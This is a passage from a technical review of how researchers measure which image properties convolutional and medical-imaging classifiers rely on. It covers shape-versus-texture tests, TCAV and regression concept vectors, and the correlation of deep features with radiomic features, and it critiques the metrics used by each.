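Here nₛ is the number of images for which the network predicts the shape's category, and nₜ is the number for which it predicts the texture's category. A network that predicts the shape's category 200 times, the texture's 600 times and some other category 480 times has a shape bias of 200/800, or 0.25. Geirhos and Michaelis found that networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. When they trained the same kind of ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with repainted textures, it learned to use shape, so the network's design did not make the preference for texture unavoidable.

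*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to this experiment. First, style transfer copies more than texture. In a picture combining a boat's shape with the texture of chairs, the "texture" includes colours and pieces of the chairs' outlines. Second, the algorithm repaints the background, so the texture covers the whole picture while the shape takes up only part of it. This favours texture because the network combines evidence from all positions. Third, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the categories' silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

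Burgert and colleagues also argue that the test measures the wrong thing. It shows which cue a network follows when two cues conflict, but ordinary photographs rarely contain such conflicts. A network might label a cat repainted with elephant skin as an elephant and still recognise a normal cat from its outline alone.

### Removing shape, texture or colour

To measure how much networks need each property, Burgert and colleagues removed one property at a time from 800 ordinary photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. They used these alterations:

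- For global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts such as a head or a wheel.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar colour and so smooths surfaces while largely preserving edges.
- For colour, they converted the photograph to grey.

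Twenty people took the same test. Each photograph appeared for a fifth of a second, and participants then chose from an alphabetical grid of category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy after each alteration as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
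| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, came closest to the human results. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the differences between their rows come from training.

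An average over categories can hide large differences between them. On the full ImageNet, local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes, but it mattered unusually little for zebras, corn and spiders' webs, which all have a repeated pattern that survives in the shuffled pieces. Knowing what a network relies on in general therefore doesn't explain its answer for a particular photograph.

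The comparison between texture and shape has a further problem, because the researchers altered shape more drastically than texture. In their checks on 800 photographs, the bilateral filter left about half of the fine detail, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the edge structure. Part of the larger drop in accuracy from shuffling may reflect this difference.

### Comparing alterations that do equal damage

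Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this. They measure how much each alteration blurs the distinction between categories, without using the network under test. A fixed formula first computes numbers for edges and patterns at several scales in 21 regions of each photograph. Standard statistical methods then find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered photographs. In the resulting space, every photograph is a point, and the separation of the categories is

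J = (scatter between categories) / (scatter within categories)

The researchers apply the same formulas to the altered photographs and compute the Semantic Degradation Index:

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If J is 4 for the original photographs, 3 after blurring and 1 after a distortion of shape, the blur has an SDI of 0.25 and the distortion an SDI of 0.75. The distortion removed three times as much of the separation as the blur, so a network that loses 20% of its accuracy to the blur and 40% to the distortion does not necessarily depend more on shape. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of both alterations and compared the accuracy losses at similar SDIs. All five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy to blurring, which they interpret as a sign that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

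This reverses Burgert and colleagues' ranking, but the matching is probably not the only reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur, which softens edges more, and the shuffled pieces with a smooth distortion of the image. In a pilot comparison without the SDI, ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy after blurring (64%) than after distortion (72%), and three of the other four networks showed the same order. Shuffling can cut a beak in half, whereas a smooth distortion only bends it. Even so, the two alterations did similar damage on the measures of edge structure.

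The SDI also has weaknesses. The researchers fitted the space, which had up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 photographs on which they then measured the separation. Some of the separation in the original photographs may therefore be accidental, and any alteration would destroy that part. The researchers report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, and they limit their conclusion to the alterations, networks, photographs and formulas they used.

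Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) return to the original question of preference in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They showed people the repainted images, and participants often disagreed about which texture they saw. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, participants scored 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape. If a texture is hard to recognise, a low count for texture may not reflect preference.

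Kim and colleagues also criticise the shape-bias formula. A network that names the shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 0.8, the same as one that names them in 80% and 20%. Shape bias can even rise as accuracy falls. This happened in the cue-conflict test when the researchers stored the weights of several networks with less and less numerical precision.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, contains 6,000 images that each show only a shape or only a texture, rather than combining two categories in one picture. The images come from ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. For each image, the researchers find the rank of the correct category in the network's full list of answers and take the reciprocal. The network's sensitivity to shape is the average of these reciprocals over the shape images, and its sensitivity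 to texture is the average over the texture images. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 4 give 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for a sensitivity of about 0.58. The texture preference is the sensitivity to texture divided by the sum of both sensitivities.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test. This supports Burgert and colleagues insofar as the network does not strongly prefer texture, but it does not strongly prefer shape either. The result also depends on the choice of categories. The same network would have had a lower texture preference if the ten texture categories had been harder to tell apart.

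The four tests partly disagree because they draw the line between texture and shape in different places. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 6 × 6 grid produces pieces about 37 pixels wide. Shuffling them preserves any pattern that repeats within 37 pixels and breaks up larger ones, so coarse stripes count partly as "local shape". Blurring removes both fine stripes and small outlines, such as the edge of an eye, so both count as "texture". The statement "the network uses texture" is therefore incomplete without the alteration used to test it, just as a co-occurrence contrast value is incomplete without its settings.

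### Medical images in colour and in grey

Burgert and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on each of five medical datasets and repeated the test. Shuffling pieces of the image lowered accuracy, but generally less than for ordinary photographs. Smoothing the texture moderately lowered accuracy on stained tissue (PathMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST), and had little effect on photographs of the retina (RetinaMNIST) and of skin lesions (DermaMNIST). Converting the images to grey substantially lowered accuracy on most datasets. The researchers conclude that medical classifiers depend more on colour than classifiers of everyday objects do.

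The fifth dataset, ChestMNIST, consists of chest X-rays, which are already grey, so converting them to grey cannot change the accuracy. The conclusion about colour therefore applies to stained slides and photographs of skin or eyes, but not to X-rays, ordinary CT or MRI. For those images, an experimenter would have to alter the intensities instead. The unchanged accuracy is not evidence about brightness or intensity, because the conversion is meant to preserve both.

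Even the results for colour images need careful interpretation. The RetinaMNIST network reached an average accuracy of only 44% over five classes, where guessing would give 20%. A drop of one percentage point therefore removes about 4% of its advantage over guessing, compared with about 1% for the nearly perfect PathMNIST network. On DermaMNIST, swapping the red, green and blue values harmed performance more than removing colour altogether. This shows that the network responds to colour, but not which part of the picture matters. Reimers and colleagues had found that two skin-lesion classifiers used the colour of the skin but not that of the lesion, and altering the whole photograph changes both.

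In *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, Silva and Comin (2026) separated intensity from texture in grey images. They cut 9 × 9 pixel patches from microscope images of the mouse brain, 539 from inside blood vessels and 539 from the background, and trained a small network to tell the two kinds apart. To remove texture, they shuffled the pixels within each patch. To remove intensity, they subtracted each patch's mean from its pixels and divided the result by the patch's standard deviation, so that all patches had the same brightness and contrast.

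Shuffling the pixels reduced accuracy by only 0.1%. Removing intensity reduced it more, and doing both reduced it by 7.1%. The network still classified more than 75% of the patches correctly after both changes, and Silva and Comin do not identify what information it used. It may have used the shape of the distribution of pixel values. A patch with a few very bright pixels and a patch with evenly spread values can have the same mean and standard deviation but differently shaped distributions, and shuffling does not change those shapes.

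Unlike Burgert and colleagues, Silva and Comin trained a new network on each altered version of the patches. Their result therefore shows how much information about vessels remains after an alteration, but not which cues the original network used. A network trained on intact patches might depend heavily on texture even though another network can do without it.

### Separate networks for each property

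Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*, built a classifier that separates shape, texture and colour, which they call a humanoid vision engine. It first isolates the object from its background and then makes one image for each property. The shape image maps estimated depth within the object's outline. The texture image consists of four grey patches from inside the object. To make the colour image, the program splits the picture of the object into waves of different widths and shifts them at random, which destroys the outline but largely preserves the mixture of colours.

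Ge and colleagues train three networks to classify these images, one each for shape, texture and colour. A small final network then combines their activations. To measure how much shape contributes to a class, they multiply each activation from the shape network by the gradient of the class probability with respect to that activation, add up the products and set a negative total to zero. They do the same for texture and colour. This resembles Grad-CAM, but each sum covers the activations for only one property, so the score measures the contribution of shape, texture or colour.

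They tested the three networks on categories chosen because shape, texture or colour seemed most important for recognising them. In an online experiment, 109 people classified the same kinds of reduced images. Each cell of the table gives the network's accuracy, followed by the participants' accuracy.

| Categories chosen for | Shape image | Texture image | Colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90%, 90% | 84%, 49% | 71%, 17% |
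| Texture | 64%, 33% | 81%, 40% | 65%, 11% |
| Colour | 70%, 32% | 73%, 20% | 82%, 47% |

Networks and people both did best on each group of categories when they saw the property Ge and colleagues had chosen that group to represent. But networks were much more accurate than people with the other images. On the shape categories, networks reached 71% accuracy from the colour image alone, while people reached 17%. This may be partly because the random shifts preserve the strength of each wave, and therefore some information about how coarse or fine the original pattern was. A label such as "colour" may therefore cover information that a person would not call colour.

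On a dataset of 200 bird species, colour contributed most. This fits the wide variation in hue scores that Nauta and colleagues found for the same dataset. Among vehicles, shape contributed most for boats, and colour for military vehicles, which were always green. These results describe the humanoid vision engine, and an existing classifier of birds or vehicles could weigh the properties differently. The engine is more useful for finding which properties distinguish the classes in a dataset than for explaining an existing classifier.

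### Side effects of an alteration

Altering one property almost always changes others. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that removing fine detail could slightly affect shape. A hue shift can have larger side effects. Shifting pure yellow (red 255, green 255, blue 0) by a tenth of the colour circle towards red gives an orange (255, 102, 0) and lowers the brightness from 226 to 136 on a common formula (0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue). If a network then stops recognising a yellow bird, the cause may be that the bird is darker.

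Converting an image to grey can remove shape as well as colour. A red patch with RGB values of 200, 50 and 50 and a green background with values of 50, 126 and 50 both turn into a grey of about 95, so the outline of the patch disappears. An experimenter can detect such effects by measuring the other properties before and after the alteration. For the hue shift, rescaling each pixel to its old brightness would also help. However, nobody can keep everything else constant, because some properties depend on each other by definition, as when an image without contrast has no texture and no visible shape.

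Altering one property at a time can also miss a property that matters. Suppose a classifier predicts melanoma if a lesion has several colours or an irregular border. If a lesion has both, neither evening out the colour nor smoothing the border changes the prediction on its own. Both properties get a score of zero, although removing them together would change the prediction to "benign". Burgert and colleagues therefore also removed properties in pairs from ordinary photographs. Networks kept the most accuracy when only shape remained, less when only texture remained and almost none when only colour remained.

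The hardest problem to rule out is that the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. Shuffling pieces of a photograph creates straight lines where the pieces meet. To measure the effect of these lines, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines from an 8 × 8 shuffle onto otherwise intact photographs. The lines alone reduced the relative accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 to 54%, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. The lines left most of the shapes visible, so a good part of the loss that looks like reliance on shape may be a reaction to unfamiliar lines. A newer network, ConvNeXtV2, kept 91% with the lines and 35% after shuffling, so the lines explain much less of its loss.

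Tests that delete the pixels a heatmap marks as important face the same difficulty. Training a new network on the altered images avoids it, but the result then describes the new network instead of the original. Generative models can produce more realistic alterations, and rescanning with different acquisition settings produces real images, but both can change several properties at once. Small alterations, like those of Nauta and colleagues, are less likely to confuse the network. However, a small shift in hue shows only how the similarity responds to slightly different colours, and the network may react quite differently when the colour is removed.

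## Finding a property as a direction inside the network

A researcher can also alter the network's activations instead of the image. A layer with 512 activations gives each image a point in a 512-dimensional space. If the network distinguishes striped surfaces from plain ones, striped images may lie towards one side of this space. The direction towards that side is a concept vector, and moving an image's activations a small step along it imitates the effect of adding stripes to the picture. This avoids the artificial edges and colours that editing can introduce, but a real image might never produce the new activations.

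### How TCAV works

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher takes these steps:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. They need not come from the training data, and about 30 photographs of a concept can be enough.
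2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. It places a flat boundary between them, and the concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped photographs and scaled to length 1.
4. For each zebra photograph x, compute the sensitivity S(x) = ∇s(x) · v, where ∇s(x) is the gradient of the zebra score s with respect to the layer's activations.
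5. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.
6. Repeat the procedure with other random photographs and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

Suppose a layer has two activations, the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the zebra score for one photograph is (2, −1). The sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of 0.01 along the vector raises the zebra score by about 0.004. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.8.

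The last step is necessary because a linear classifier produces a vector for any two sets of images, even if the images within each set have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues typically train 500 vectors and apply a t-test. In one layer of a popular network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the test correctly discarded it. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the scores with those of vectors computed from random images alone.

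The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. It is 1 whether they are all 0.001 or all 10, so it measures how consistently a concept raises the class score, not how strongly.

Kim and colleagues also checked TCAV against an approximately known answer. They printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They tested the networks on photographs without captions, where only a network that relied on the picture could stay accurate. All four networks relied on the picture to recognise cabs, and TCAV gave the picture a high score each time. For cucumbers, the networks varied in how much they relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores rose and fell with their accuracy. Fifty people who saw heatmaps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the caption or the picture was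 more important only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence for TCAV, but a caption and a picture are much easier to separate than brightness and texture.

In a medical test, the network graded diabetic damage to the retina from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high scores. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that usually indicates a higher grade also had a fairly high score. This may explain why the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, though the researchers did not retrain the network to find out.

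### From presence to amount

Every photograph has some brightness and most have some texture, whereas a zebra's stripes are either present or absent. To use TCAV for brightness, a researcher would have to choose a threshold. With a threshold of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, images with mean intensities of 99 and 101 go into opposite sets, while images with 101 and 250 go into the same one. The linear classifier then has to separate images of nearly equal brightness, and its training labels don't record the large difference between 101 and 250.

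Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier with a linear regression. A fixed formula, such as those for co-occurrence measures, first computes the amount c(x) of the property in each concept image. The regression then finds the vector v that best predicts this amount from the activations a(x):

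c(x) = v · a(x) + error

The result is a regression concept vector, which points in the direction in which the predicted amount increases fastest. The sensitivity formula stays the same, with f(x) as the network's probability of a tumour:

S(x) = ∇f(x) · v

A positive sensitivity means that a small step towards more of the property raises the probability. To summarise many images, Graziani and colleagues use the bidirectional relevance score:

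Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

R² is the share of the variation in the property that the regression explains. For example, if R² is 0.6, the mean sensitivity is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.04, Br is 0.6 × (0.02/0.04) = 0.3. The researchers then divide the scores of all properties by the largest absolute value. If a second property has a Br of −0.6, the two scores become 0.5 and −1. At least one property therefore always gets 1 or −1, even if the network barely responds to any of them.

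Br was meant to include the size of the sensitivities, which TCAV ignores, but it does so only partly. If every sensitivity in the example were ten times as large, the mean would be 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, but Br would still be 0.3. Br therefore measures how well the regression fits and how uniform the sensitivities are. A reader also needs the mean sensitivity to know how strongly a property affects the output.

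### Cell nuclei in breast cancer

Graziani and colleagues applied the method to a ResNet101, a convolutional network with 101 layers, which they had trained to find tumours in small patches of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. It classified 92.4% of the validation patches correctly. Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by the size, shape and texture of the cell nuclei, so the researchers measured these properties in 300 patches of breast tissue from another dataset, in which people had outlined the nuclei by hand.

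They then computed the network's sensitivities on 300 patches of lymph node tissue. Co-occurrence contrast within the nuclei had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so more contrast tended to raise the tumour probability. Co-occurrence correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so more correlation tended to lower it. The researchers relate the contrast result to unusually dark nuclei, which pathologists regard as a sign of abnormality. But contrast, unlike correlation, changes with the scale of the intensities, so this result might reflect staining as much as texture.

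Two shape measures, eccentricity and the Euler number (the number of pieces in a region minus the number of holes), had Br scores near zero. Their R² was low or unstable, and their vectors may have been random directions. The Euler number of an intact nucleus without holes is always 1, so the regression may have had little variation to learn from. A Br near zero in such a case shows only that the regression found no reliable direction for the measure, not that the network ignores shape. The factor R² was still useful, because TCAV alone gave the Euler number a p-value of 0.01, while Br gave it 1.0.

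A follow-up paper, *Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020), addressed a weakness of the regression. If every position counts separately, a convolutional layer can have millions of activations, and a regression on 300 patches can then fit accidental patterns. The researchers therefore reduced each feature map to its average or its maximum. In the deepest layer they tested, using the maximum raised R² from 0.46 to 0.60 for nuclear area and from 0.43 to 0.63 for co-occurrence contrast. In early layers, averaging often ruined the fit, and in the first layer it gave an R² of zero for all measures.

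They also report new scores for the four measures that the regression could predict:

| Measure of the nuclei | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Co-occurrence contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Sum of squared co-occurrence entries | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Co-occurrence correlation | 0.01 | −1 |

For area, the two scores imply opposite directions. TCAV is below 0.5, so most patches had a negative sensitivity, but Br is positive, so the mean sensitivity was positive. Both can be true. For example, sensitivities of −1, −1 and 5 have a mean of 1. Larger nuclei would then raise the tumour score on average but lower it for most patches.

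### Handwritten digits and the eyes of premature infants

Graziani and colleagues also tested the method on a network that tells handwritten ones from zeros, where the answer is fairly obvious because ones are longer and thinner. Eccentricity had a Br of 0.92, area −1 and perimeter −0.92, so more elongation favoured "one" and more area or perimeter favoured "zero". The TCAV scores were 1 for eccentricity and 0 for both area and perimeter. A score of 0 is as informative as a score of 1, because it means that more area or perimeter lowered the score for "one" in every image. The researchers nevertheless conclude that TCAV identified only eccentricity as relevant.

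The second medical application was retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants. Doctors look for "plus disease", in which the vessels of the retina are abnormally wide and twisted. The network classified black-and-white masks of the vessels, which contain no brightness or colour information from the original image, as normal, pre-plus or plus. Regressions on averaged feature maps predicted six measures of vessel width, curvature and twisting with an R² between 0.54 and 0.80, depending on the measure and the layer.

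These values show that the layers contain information about the vessels. But the regressions used only normal and plus images, and vessel width differs between these two groups by definition. A direction that merely separates healthy from diseased eyes would also predict width to some degree.

### Decodable properties and used properties

A property is decodable from a layer if a simple model can predict it from the activations, even if the network does not use it. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could identify colours accurately in every layer they tested, but a network can encode colour in its layers without colour affecting the final score. Graziani and colleagues note that R² does not measure a concept's influence on a decision.

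The sensitivity is zero when the score doesn't change along the concept vector, so it answers this objection only if the vector represents the property and nothing else. Suppose a layer has two activations, where the first is brightness plus the amount of hair in the picture and the second is the amount of hair. The first minus the second is the brightness, so a regression produces the vector (1, −1), or about (0.71, −0.71) at length 1. If the classifier's score is the second activation, brightening the picture doesn't change the score, but the sensitivity to brightness is −0.71. If the score is the sum of both activations, brightening the picture raises it, but the sensitivity is zero.

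Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, correct this by reversing the regression. They predict each activation from the property t, which gives the vector

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

Here cov(a, t) is the vector of covariances between each activation and the property, and var(t) is the property's variance. In the example, if hair and brightness are unrelated, their covariance is zero, so the vector is (1, 0) and both sensitivities are correct. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula gives the difference between the mean activations of images with the concept and images without it.

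To test their method, Pahde and colleagues planted known concepts in three datasets. They took X-rays of children's hands, which a network used to estimate bone age, and brightened 20% of the images in one of five age groups. They also added timestamps to photographs of melanomas and generated artificial birds with known body parts. They could then compare versions of an image with and without the concept to determine its true direction in the activations.

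The new vectors were closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's vectors in all 13 convolutional layers of the network tested, for all three datasets. But the linear classifier's vectors better separated images with the concept from images without it. Separation accuracy, a common check on the quality of a concept vector, can therefore be higher for the less faithful vector.

The brightness change in this experiment was either present or absent, but the covariance formula also works with continuous measures. It could replace the regression that Graziani and colleagues used, which can be distorted in the same way as the linear classifier.

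### Correlated properties

The covariance formula removes hair from the brightness vector only if hair and brightness are unrelated in the concept images. If hairy skin is usually darker in those images, the vector contains both. In the digit experiment, the vectors for eccentricity and perimeter were almost exact opposites, at an angle of 174 degrees, because the elongated digits among the zeros and ones also have shorter outlines. A network that is sensitive to one of these vectors is about equally sensitive to the other in the opposite direction, so the scores can't determine which property matters.

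Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated the resulting error with Elements, a collection of artificial images of coloured and patterned shapes. They trained one network on images where every combination of colour, shape and pattern was equally likely, and another on images where only triangles could be red. Both networks had to recognise striped triangles, whatever their colour. Only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers of the first network, but "red" did too in the second. Yet the second network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it is unlikely to have used red.

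A researcher can detect such overlaps by computing the cosine similarity between concept vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. When red and triangles occurred only together, the similarity between their vectors was nearly as high as that of each concept with itself. To address the overlap, Kim and colleagues suggest training the linear classifier to separate two related concepts from each other, such as stripes from dots, instead of from random images. Whatever the two concepts share then largely cancels out, and the score applies to the difference between them.

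### Changing the images or the layer

The choice of concept images also affects the result. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues used one scene-recognition network to compute vectors for 32 concepts from each of two photograph collections. Within their own collections, the vectors ranked an image with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time on average. But the mean cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08, and for "rock" it was −0.02. In a 512-dimensional space, two random directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the paired vectors had little in common.

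The collections differed in content. Dogs, for instance, appeared in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend concept images that resemble the network's training data. The breast cancer experiment followed this advice only partly, since it used breast tissue to explain a network trained on lymph nodes. For TCAV, though, the comparison covers only the vectors, and different vectors can still produce similar scores.

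The random images add variation even when the concept images stay the same. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) note in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a user might get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and confirm this on photographs, text and tables. The TCAV score often stays unstable even as N grows. If 60 of 100 zebra photographs have a clearly positive sensitivity and the other 40 have a sensitivity near zero, tiny changes in the vector can flip many of those 40 signs, so the score can lie anywhere between 0.6 and 1.

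Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend dividing a fixed supply of random images among many runs with moderately sized sets and averaging the scores. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so 25 runs reduce the standard deviation to a fifth of its single-run value. A researcher who needs the vector, for example to remove a shortcut from a network, should use as many random images as possible in one run and take the difference of means. Both methods reduce only the error from random sampling, so if the concept images are unsuitable, the result can be stable and still be wrong.

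The choice of layer can change whether a property appears to raise or lower a class score. In one of the Elements networks, Nicolson and colleagues found that a cross appeared to raise a class score when tested in one layer and lower it when tested in the next, although linear classifiers identified shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both. Such conflicts can arise because adding the same step to different activations in one layer rarely produces the same change in the next. With ReLU between the layers, for example, adding 1 to a value of 2 raises the output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to a value of −3 leaves it at zero.

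They advise testing several layers and trusting a result more when the layers agree. Complete disagreement was rare, but in 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements, and 14% of those in a network trained on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the majority. An explanation based on a single layer is therefore risky.

### A second look at melanoma

Nicolson and colleagues then tried TCAV on a network that detects melanoma, using concept images that experts had labelled with 12 clinical features. The results seemed reassuring at first because many atypical or irregular features had high scores for melanoma across layers, as a dermatologist would expect.

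The vectors themselves were poor. With random skin images as the second set, the linear classifiers separated the clinical features with only 50–65% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Using images that the experts had marked as lacking the feature raised the accuracy to 60–75%, but features with opposite meanings then often had the most similar vectors. For example, the vector for regular vessels was most similar to the one for irregular vessels. Both may have represented only the presence of vessels, because the linear classifier had contrasted each with images that showed none. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical scores is meaningful, however well the scores fit medical knowledge.

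Simple artefacts were easier to find, with accuracies of 80–90% for dark corners, dark borders and rulers. A ruler raised the melanoma score in one layer but lowered it in a later one, although the accuracies in the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. The evidence that the network used dark corners was weak.

### Newer uses of concept vectors

TCAV describes a whole class and does not show where in an image a concept appears. Visual-TCAV, which De Santis and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a heatmap for each concept and an estimate of its contribution to a single prediction. As Wenkmann and Garreau describe it, the method uses the difference of means for its vectors and builds on integrated gradients, which adds up gradients from a neutral baseline to the actual image. This can detect an influence that a single gradient misses, for instance when a melanoma score is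 already so close to 1 that small changes hardly affect it. Elisha and colleagues also base their concept heatmaps on differences of means, but contrast each concept with the other discovered concepts instead of with random images.

Researchers have also begun to use concept vectors during training. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) adds a term based on them to a medical network's training loss. It considers four ways of representing a concept: a linear classifier's vector, the difference of means, regression concept vectors and curved regions of the activation space. The regions can represent a property that has no single direction, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the time needed to compute them grows with the square of the number of random images, while the time for vectors grows linearly.

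*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) extends the regression approach to models that process both images and text. A separate vision-language model scores how well each concept fits each image, and a linear regression predicts these scores from the activations. The method then ranks each concept by the sensitivity along the resulting vector. Because no person has to label the images, it can test tens of thousands of concepts. But the scores come from another network, so a vector labelled "coarse texture" represents whatever that network associates with the phrase. Testing so many concepts also produces chance findings. At a significance level of 0.01, a test of 20,000 irrelevant concepts would flag about 200 of them.

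## Matching a network's features to measured image features

A concept vector combines all the activations in a layer. A simpler post-hoc method is to take each activation separately and look for a measured image property that rises and falls with it. Researchers call these activations deep features and usually take them from one of the last layers, so that each image has one value per feature. If a deep feature is high whenever a lesion has a coarse texture, researchers might label it "coarse texture". Another method is to train a simple model to predict the classifier's output from measured properties, without using the activations.

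### Rad4XCNN

Prinzi, Militello and colleagues (2024), in *Rad4XCNN*, matched deep features with radiomic features in breast ultrasound. They first trained their networks on a public collection of images, then on lesions from a hospital in Palermo. Part of the Palermo collection of 237 lesions served as a test set, and 115 lesions from a hospital in Cefalù served as an external test. The method has four steps:

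1. Train a network to classify lesions as benign or malignant, and record its deep features for every lesion.
2. Outline each lesion and compute its radiomic features, 474 in this case.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between every deep feature and every radiomic feature. This ranks the lesions by each of the two values and measures how well the rankings agree.
4. For each radiomic feature, count the deep features whose correlation reaches a threshold. The researchers tried 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45.

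Matched features are assumed to describe the same phenomenon. The network itself stays unchanged, so the explanation costs no accuracy. The researchers also trained classifiers on the radiomic features alone:

| | Palermo test | Cefalù |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72% | 73% |
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 78% | 70% |
| Vision transformer | 83% | 63% |
| Best radiomic classifier | 58% | 61% |

A vision transformer divides the image into patches and relates every patch to all the others. In Palermo, the transformer classified only four more lesions correctly than ResNet50, 30 against 26 out of 36. The paper lists 47 test lesions, but the networks' percentages are consistent with 36. Prinzi and colleagues chose ResNet50 for the explanation because it did best in Cefalù.

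Energy (the sum of squared intensities) and total energy had the most matches with ResNet50's deep features, with 15 at the threshold of 0.30 but only 2 at 0.45. Total energy is energy multiplied by pixel size, so the two are one finding if all images have the same pixel size. The other matches were with three measures of "non-uniformity", which describe how unevenly runs, patches or neighbourhoods of similar grey levels are distributed over different sizes. Prinzi and colleagues relate energy to a lesion's grey level and note that most malignant lesions look dark in ultrasound.

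The correlations may instead reflect lesion size, because all five measures increase with it. Run length non-uniformity, for example, squares the number of runs of each length, adds the squares and divides by the total number of runs. A lesion with 8 runs of length 1 and 8 of length 2 has a value of (64 + 64)/16 = 8. A lesion twice as large with the same texture has 16 of each and a value of 16. The network could detect size, since the researchers placed small lesions on a black background to fill the 128 × 128 input. However, they report no match with the shape measures, which normally include area, so size may not be the whole explanation. Recomputing the correlations with area held fixed would help show how much of them is due to size.

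Even a correlation of 0.45 means the two rankings share only about a fifth of their variation (0.45² ≈ 0.20). The paper's formula also includes only positive correlations, so it would exclude a deep feature that fell steadily as energy rose.

The researchers found no matches for the vision transformer. They suggest that convolutional networks and radiomic features both describe local patterns, while transformers capture the wider context. Matches could also be missing because the network spreads a property over many deep features. If lesion size were the sum of 100 uncorrelated deep features with equal variance, each would have a correlation of only about 0.1 with size. None would reach the threshold, although a regression on all 100 could recover the size exactly.

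A match also does not show that the deep feature affects the diagnosis, because the method never uses the weights that connect deep features to the class score. In addition, the radiomic classifiers learned little that was useful in Cefalù, since calling every lesion there benign would have been right 61% of the time. ResNet50 must have used information that they missed, and matches with radiomic features may not explain it.

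Researchers still interpret such correlations as explanations. *Rad-VLSM* (2026), which describes a system for medical segmentation and diagnosis, reports correlations between deep and radiomic features that peak at about 0.52. It presents this as a "profound interpretability perspective", although even the two most strongly correlated features share only about 27% of their variance.

### Lung nodules in radiologists' terms

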